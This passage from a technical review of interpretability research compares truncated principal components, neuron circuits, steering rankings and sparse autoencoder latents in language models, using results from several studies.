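The largest component has about eight times the variance of any other. The core neurons hold 88% of its energy, so truncation would work well and would produce a component for weekdays in general. The differences between individual days are spread across six other components. These have equal variance, so their axes are arbitrary, and truncating them would not reliably produce a component for Monday or any other single day.

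Broader tests suggest that shared structure is common. Shafran and colleagues factorized the features again to get more general ones, then compared the tokens each general feature promoted with those promoted by the specific features beneath it. In Llama, the general feature promoted 46% of the specific features' tokens, compared with 5% for randomly chosen features. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

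### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few neurons a model needs for a specific task. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should prefer "are" to "is". A matching input, "The parent", should reverse this preference. Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb. Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs for choosing neurons and 40 for testing them.

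Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. If neuron j has activation aⱼ on the original input and aⱼ′ on the matching one, its estimated effect is

effectⱼ ≈ (aⱼ − aⱼ′) × ∂m/∂aⱼ

The derivative measures how much m changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Networks are nonlinear, so a derivative at one point can be misleading. One method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative over activations between aⱼ′ and aⱼ. Another, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear approximations, then computes the derivative in a single pass.

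The neurons with the largest effects form a circuit. To test it, the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m for the circuit − m with all neurons averaged) ÷ (m for the full model − m with all neurons averaged)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness ratio of 1. A second test replaced the activations of the circuit's neurons with their averages and left the other neurons intact. If the circuit is complete, the faithfulness ratio should fall to 0 in this test.

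With Integrated Gradients, circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output, probably because the output lies in residual-stream coordinates, which the architecture doesn't fix. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and the neurons did as well as SAE latents. Results on two Gemma 2 models were consistent with these findings.

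Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 neurons are fewer than one in 2,000. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The test averages only MLP neurons and leaves the attention layers intact, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

#### Why effect and variance select different neurons

The ranking uses neither variance over ordinary text nor the weights of any component. A made-up four-neuron layer shows how much this can matter. Let s be 3 in program code and −3 in prose, and let n be 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. Suppose s and n are independent and each takes its two values equally often.

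| Neuron | Activation | Weight in PC1 | Difference between plural and singular | Change in output per unit of activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | s | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | n | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2n | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |

Truncating PC1 to two neurons keeps neurons 1 and 2 and loses none of the component, but those neurons don't influence which verb the network chooses. Ranking neurons by the difference between plural and singular puts neuron 3 first. Ranking them by effect puts neuron 4 first, although it has the smallest variance in the layer. A probe for grammatical number could use either neuron 3 or neuron 4, since each identifies it perfectly.

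A circuit of 200 neurons doesn't imply that any principal component truncates well to 200 neurons, because a component may need thousands of neurons even in a layer where a few neurons control each task.

#### Interpreting the selected neurons

In a second test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 neurons with large effects. Arora and colleagues used existing, automatically generated descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

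One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar role across the dataset of 50 questions. Changing its strength could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state for most of these questions.

The researchers chose the 23 neurons, only 9% of the circuit, because the neurons' descriptions made sense. They also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

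### Comparing ways to choose units for steering

Rankings are easiest to compare when researchers use the same model and tasks and change only the ranking rule. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rankings this way on Gemma-2-9B. They collected pairs of correct and incorrect responses, chose up to 100 coordinates from the MLP layers and increased or decreased their activations. The table gives the average accuracy on five tasks in commonsense reasoning and mathematics.

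| How the coordinates were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.2% |
| At random | 79.1% |
| Largest difference in activation between correct and incorrect responses | 83.1% |
| Most consistent difference | 84.0% |

For the last rule, Feng and colleagues calculated the share of pairs in which a coordinate was higher for the correct response than for the incorrect one, and chose the coordinates whose share was closest to 0% or 100%. A coordinate that differs greatly in a few pairs ranks high by size but not by consistency.

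Ranking by size resembles truncating a difference-in-means direction, and it achieved about 85% of the best rule's improvement. This is the most favourable evidence for keeping large weights, but it applies to a direction that already separates good responses from bad ones, which a principal component may not do.

Coordinates with large weights can also be harmful. Feng and colleagues steered 32 single coordinates in one attention head of LLaMA-2-7B. Some improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions and others reduced it. The best one raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 73.7% for steering the whole head, though part of its lead may be luck because it was the best of 32.

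Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) show how much the combination of units matters in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They looked for coordinates of attention-head outputs that, when changed, make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. They first ranked the coordinates by estimated effect, then used an optimiser to repeatedly revise which ones to change and how strongly.

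Without any intervention, average accuracy was between 1% and 28%, depending on the model and type of task. With 64 coordinates, it was 53% to 74% for the initial selection and 86% to 98% after the revisions. Some coordinates with large estimated effects reduced the correct answer's logit when the researchers changed them alone, and the best strength for one coordinate depended on the strength of another. Refitting had a similar benefit in the French food data, but in this experiment the units interact through later layers of the network, so their covariance matrix isn't enough to find the best combination.

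An attention head's output, like the residual stream, has no fixed axes. A small set of its coordinates can therefore control a task even if the individual coordinates are not natural units of the network.

Ernst and colleagues then applied their method to open-ended writing. In Gemma-2-9B, they examined 150 concepts that they could steer with 256 coordinates each. The concepts ranged from grammar to subject matter, but 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of these sets. Coordinates that strongly affect one concept may therefore affect writing in general. Before naming a truncated component after its largest neurons, researchers should check whether the same neurons also dominate unrelated components.

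### What these results imply for truncated components

The success of 143-neuron features shows that MLP layers contain useful directions that involve few neurons, but PCA could still miss them. Suppose two independent features have the same variance, and each uses 143 neurons of its own with equal weights. PCA may return their sum, which weights all 286 neurons equally. Cutting it to 143 neurons could keep about half of each feature's neurons, and the truncated score would correlate only about 0.71 with either feature. If one feature has clearly more variance, PC1 is that feature alone, and truncation to 143 neurons recovers it exactly.

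Label-based rankings are most useful for interpreting a component after truncation. If the truncated score predicts a label as well as the full score does, the kept neurons contain the relevant information. The comparison should include the same number of randomly chosen neurons, because many weak neurons can jointly predict a label. It should also include a probe refitted to the kept neurons, which would show whether a truncated score predicts poorly because of the neurons kept or because of their weights.

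Causal rankings can test whether truncation preserves a component's influence on the output. Let v be a component and let gⱼ be the change in the output per unit change in neuron j. Moving the activations a small distance t along v changes the output by approximately

t × Σ vⱼgⱼ

Truncation keeps only some of the terms in this sum, then divides them by the square root of the energy kept. If the gⱼ are proportional to the weights vⱼ, the effect is multiplied by the cosine between the truncated and full directions. Keeping the top 1% of Gaussian weights would then preserve 29% of the effect. But truncation can remove almost the entire effect if the network responds mainly to neurons with small weights, and can reverse the effect if the terms have different signs. One backward pass through the network gives all the gⱼ for an input, so a researcher can estimate how much truncation will change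 the effect before running any interventions.

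## Comparisons of principal components with sparse autoencoders

Several studies have scored principal components and SAE latents on the same task. All of them used full components, with weights on every unit, so their results apply to components before truncation.

### Describing directions automatically

In an early comparison, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the latents with principal components, single coordinates, random directions and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for scores that are as far from normally distributed as possible. They scored 150 directions of each kind with an automatic procedure:

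1. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which the direction is highly active and writes a description.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the direction's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five of them highly active and five random.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

In the early residual-stream layers, SAE latents scored far higher than all the alternatives. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied a lot between individual latents. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

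The procedure suits directions that are inactive on most tokens. A description such as "legal terms" also implies zeros on all other text, but a principal component has a nonzero score on almost every token, and its highest-scoring texts show only one end of its range. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the test using only random fragments. All the scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially in early layers.

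Single residual-stream coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions, so cutting a principal component to a few of them is unlikely to make it more meaningful. PCA maximises the variance of the activations, but among the latents this variance was almost unrelated to the interpretability score, with a correlation of 0.02.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared the methods in a patching experiment. Pythia-410M reads a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to someone, and should complete it with "Bob". In an altered version, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". The researchers copied the values of selected directions from the altered run into the original one:

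x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ, summed over the selected directions

Here cⱼ is the value of direction dⱼ on the original sentence, and c̄ⱼ is its value on the altered one. It took fewer SAE latents than principal components to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the altered sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity.

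PCA does have the advantage that copying all its components reproduces the altered activation exactly. Copying all the latents leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the predictions stayed further from the target with the sparser dictionaries.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the automatic labels of public SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For each concept, they used 72 training texts that expressed it and 72 that did not.

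They tested two uses of PCA. The first took PC1 of the activations on the texts that expressed the concept. The second, linear artificial tomography, paired activations at random, scaled each pair's difference to length one, and took PC1 of the scaled differences.

The table shows results averaged over the four layers. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering score combines ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency, with a maximum of 2.

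| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PC1 of pairwise differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PC1 of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The ordinary PC1 did worse than the labelled SAE latent on both tasks at all four layers. In detection, however, their scores were much closer to each other than to the score of the difference in means. The PC1 of pairwise differences detected concepts better than the labelled latent at three of the four layers.

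The SAE's detection score depended mostly on which latent the researchers used. Using the training texts to choose the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, although a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. For PCA, Wu and colleagues always used the first component. A closer comparison would use the training texts to choose among several hundred components.

The first component is also unlikely to capture the concept. In texts about a single topic, PC1 follows whatever varies most between tokens, and subtracting the mean removes anything all the tokens share. Including the texts without the concept made no significant difference, so the missing contrast doesn't fully explain the poor result.

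Steering with SAEs also improves with better labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matched the latents of Gemma-2-9B to tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and tested how well this predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and layer and chose a steering strength for each latent.

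At several sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters, had in AxBench. Prompting still did better than the latents. It also scored higher than it had with the original labels, which suggests that the tags were easier concepts. Easier concepts may also explain part of the SAE's improvement. Principal components might improve too if researchers selected and labelled them with equal care.

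### Changing one variable inside the model

A direction can detect a concept without isolating it from related information. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested isolation in *MIB* with multiple-choice questions. They assumed that the model first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. A second prompt has the correct option in another position and uses different letters.

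If the researchers copy only the position from the second prompt to the first, the model should answer with the letter at that position in the first prompt. If they copy only the letter, the model should answer with the second prompt's letter. Accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer.

For each method, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that selects which directions to copy. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

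| Questions | Variable | Model | Single coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Letter | Gemma-2-2B | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) |
| School science | Position | Gemma-2-2B | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| School science | Letter | Llama-3.1-8B | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) |
| School science | Position | Llama-3.1-8B | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |
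| Colours of objects | Letter | Gemma-2-2B | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) |
| Colours of objects | Position | Gemma-2-2B | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) |
| Colours of objects | Letter | Llama-3.1-8B | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) |
| Colours of objects | Position | Llama-3.1-8B | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) |

Principal components beat SAE latents by 8 to 17 points on the science questions. On the colour questions, SAE latents had the higher average in three of four cases, but principal components were at least as good in all four at the best layer.

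Mueller and colleagues suspect that having only about 100 colour questions hurt PCA. If each question supplies one activation vector, 100 vectors span at most 99 dimensions after centring, out of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Copying components can't transfer anything outside that span. The SAEs came from public collections, so their directions were not learned from these few questions.

On a third task, about a city's continent, country and language, SAE latents led by only one to three points. On two-digit addition, the two methods were within a point of each other, and neither clearly isolated the carried digit.

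Masks over single coordinates had a higher average than masks over SAE latents in every comparison, and they beat principal components in most. This is encouraging for methods that select coordinates, but it doesn't test truncation, because the coordinates were chosen using the task and the masks could keep far more of them than the few that make a component easy to list.

Later papers have tested more flexible methods on the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mixture of factor analysers, which fits a separate factor model in each region of activation space instead of using one set of directions for all inputs. It reports that this method beat SAEs by up to 15 points on the colour questions and also beat PCA in Gemma. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results. The best linear directions, from either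 PCA or an SAE, may therefore miss part of how a model represents a variable.

### SAE latents that reconstruct principal components

PCA and SAEs sometimes recover the same direction. An SAE needs two latents to represent a principal component in full, because a component's score t can be negative but a latent's activation can't:

tv = max(t, 0) · v + max(−t, 0) · (−v)

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many such opposed pairs among the dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) of Gemma 2 2B. One pair reconstructed most of PC1. Its latents had a cosine above 0.75 with PC1, so PC1 accounts for at least 56% of their squared length. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents did not remove these latents or add many more.

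The pair had no readily interpretable meaning, which is unsurprising given Delisle and Tan's finding that PC1 often reflects massive activations and contains little information about the text. PCA and SAEs both optimise reconstruction, so their agreement on a direction shows that it matters for reconstruction, not that it represents a concept.

Even the first five principal components accounted for little of the other dense latents' length, yet many of these latents had a recognisable function. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others affected the model's certainty about the next token. Near the end of the model, 21 dense latents each promoted or suppressed tokens that began with a particular letter.

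These signals are active on many tokens, as a component's scores are, but a search limited to the leading components would miss them. When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no dense latents appeared, so the signals come from the model rather than from SAE training. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They warn that the latents may span the right subspace without matching the model's own directions, since mixtures of frequently active directions can reconstruct the activations equally well. PCA has the same problem when components have similar variance.

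### One component or two latents in a neutrino model

Checking what a direction represents is easier in a model trained on physical measurements. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies a transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries.

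The tenth principal component combined the quality of an event's signal with its brightness. The SAE had one latent for bright, clean events and another for events dominated by auxiliary pulses, which are more susceptible to noise. The latents detected these events with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.84, respectively. After the researchers matched events on brightness, pulse counts and direction, the AUROCs were at least 0.79 and 0.85.

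The SAE's advantage may be smaller than this suggests. Events with many auxiliary pulses are also dimmer, so quality and brightness largely form a single axis in these data, and the two latents respond to opposite ends of it. An SAE needs a separate latent for each end because its activations can't be negative. Splitting the component's score at zero would also give one measure for each end. A fair comparison would put both halves through the tests that the latents passed.

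The separation was only partly reproducible. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs from different random starting points. A counterpart of the bright-event latent appeared in all four and passed the tests in three, but the auxiliary latent passed only in the main SAE.

Neither latent had much effect on the model's main task, which is to predict the direction a neutrino came from. Removing the bright-event latent increased the average error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents. Removing a dense latent that had failed the tests for a specific meaning increased the error by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events. The bright-event latent did affect the output of an additional network that the researchers trained to estimate the size of the error. Whether a direction is causally important therefore depends on which output is measured.

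### Are SAE latents the right standard?

In "Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features," Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose challenge the idea that SAE latents are a model's true features. If latents were the true features, one could judge a truncated component by whether it matched one. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, many latents also had no match in another run, even with PC1 removed. Unless some variances are equal, PCA gives the same components every time on the same data, apart from their signs, though these components can still be mixtures of features.

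*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The data had 3,200 features in random directions among 100 units, with an average of 20 active at a time, and the SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents.

When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%, mainly the most common features. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

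PCA would do worse at this task. It returns at most 100 components for 100 units, so it would recover only 3% of the features even if every component matched a different one. Even the weaker SAEs found more than 200 features when frequencies varied. If the features were equally common and had random directions, the principal components would be mixtures of features, as in the earlier example with 40,960 features.

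On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, another fixed the encoder, and a third let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
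|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prediction of labels from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third restriction is looser than it may seem. If r is the random starting direction and f is any direction orthogonal to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The similar scores therefore imply that these tests can't distinguish an accurate direction from a rough approximation, but not that purely random directions are just as good. A truncated component that passed the same tests would also need to be compared with a random baseline.

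SAEs are also hard to justify as a way to predict known labels. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines match or beat probes that use SAE latents. In the neutrino model, a linear probe on all 256 numbers achieved an AUROC of 0.925 at identifying events with large reconstruction errors, while no single latent passed the tests for this property.

Defenders of SAEs reply that prediction is the wrong test. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than for acting on known ones. Probes and differences in means can't do this because someone has to name the concept first. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, for example, found that some of their SAE latents varied with the compass direction of an event, which they had not set out to find. None of those latents passed the later tests, so hypotheses suggested by an SAE still need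 to be confirmed by other means.

SAEs don't need labels, which is an advantage over supervised methods but not over PCA. For discovery, SAEs improve on PCA by producing many more directions than there are units, without requiring them to be orthogonal. But researchers must then check many more candidates, some of which will match a concept by chance.

### Do decoder directions use few units?

SAE training doesn't push the entries of a decoder direction towards zero. In the residual stream, the training objective doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If a rotation R turns every activation x into Rx, the SAE can replace its decoder D with RD and its encoder E with ERᵀ, and rotate its offsets to match. Its latent activations and reconstruction error stay the same, but a decoder direction that had one nonzero entry may now have all its entries nonzero.

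Decoder directions could still be concentrated for other reasons. Some of the model's features may lie along outlier coordinates. The optimiser could also contribute, since researchers commonly train SAEs with Adam, which probably causes many of the outlier coordinates in language models.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a little evidence, from two latents that may not be typical. One latent responded only to apostrophes. They compared it with the residual-stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes, which also responded to other tokens and ranked only tenth among the coordinates the latent read from. The SAE's encoder and decoder shared weights, so the latent's decoder direction didn't lie mainly along that coordinate either. They described the other latent, which was also active on the apostrophe, as an outlier-dimension feature.

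Concentration would be simple to measure across a whole dictionary. For each decoder direction in Gemma-2-2B, one could compute the share of the sum of squares that comes from the 23 entries largest in magnitude (1% of all entries). A random direction would give about 8%. Restricted SAEs scored well on interpretability with directions close to random ones, so a good score doesn't require a share much above 8%.

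The answer may differ for SAEs trained on MLP neurons, since the architecture fixes the axes of those neurons. In the matrix factorization experiments described earlier, features with 143 neurons detected concepts about as well as public SAEs did. Concentrated directions can therefore be competitive, but the experiments don't show that SAEs find them.

### How truncation could change the results

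Results for full components may not hold for truncated ones, though the change in detection may be small. If truncated and full scores are roughly normal and correlate at 0.9, and the difference between them is unrelated to the concept, PC1's AUROC in AxBench would fall from 0.652 to about 0.64. Truncation could also improve detection if the dropped units mainly contributed signal from other concepts. In the simulated example from Zou and colleagues, truncation similarly brought PC1 closer to a hidden factor.

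The effect of truncation on steering is harder to predict. AxBench selects the best steering strength for each concept, so a larger multiplier could compensate if truncation only weakened the effect. But a larger multiplier would also change the kept units more, which could make the text less fluent. If the dropped units had caused most of the effect, no multiplier would help.

Truncation also complicates copying variables between prompts. Full components are orthogonal, so copying the score of one leaves the others unchanged. Truncated components can share units without being orthogonal, so copying one may alter another that was supposed to stay fixed. An experiment on the science questions would need to correct for this overlap before comparing truncated components with SAE latents.
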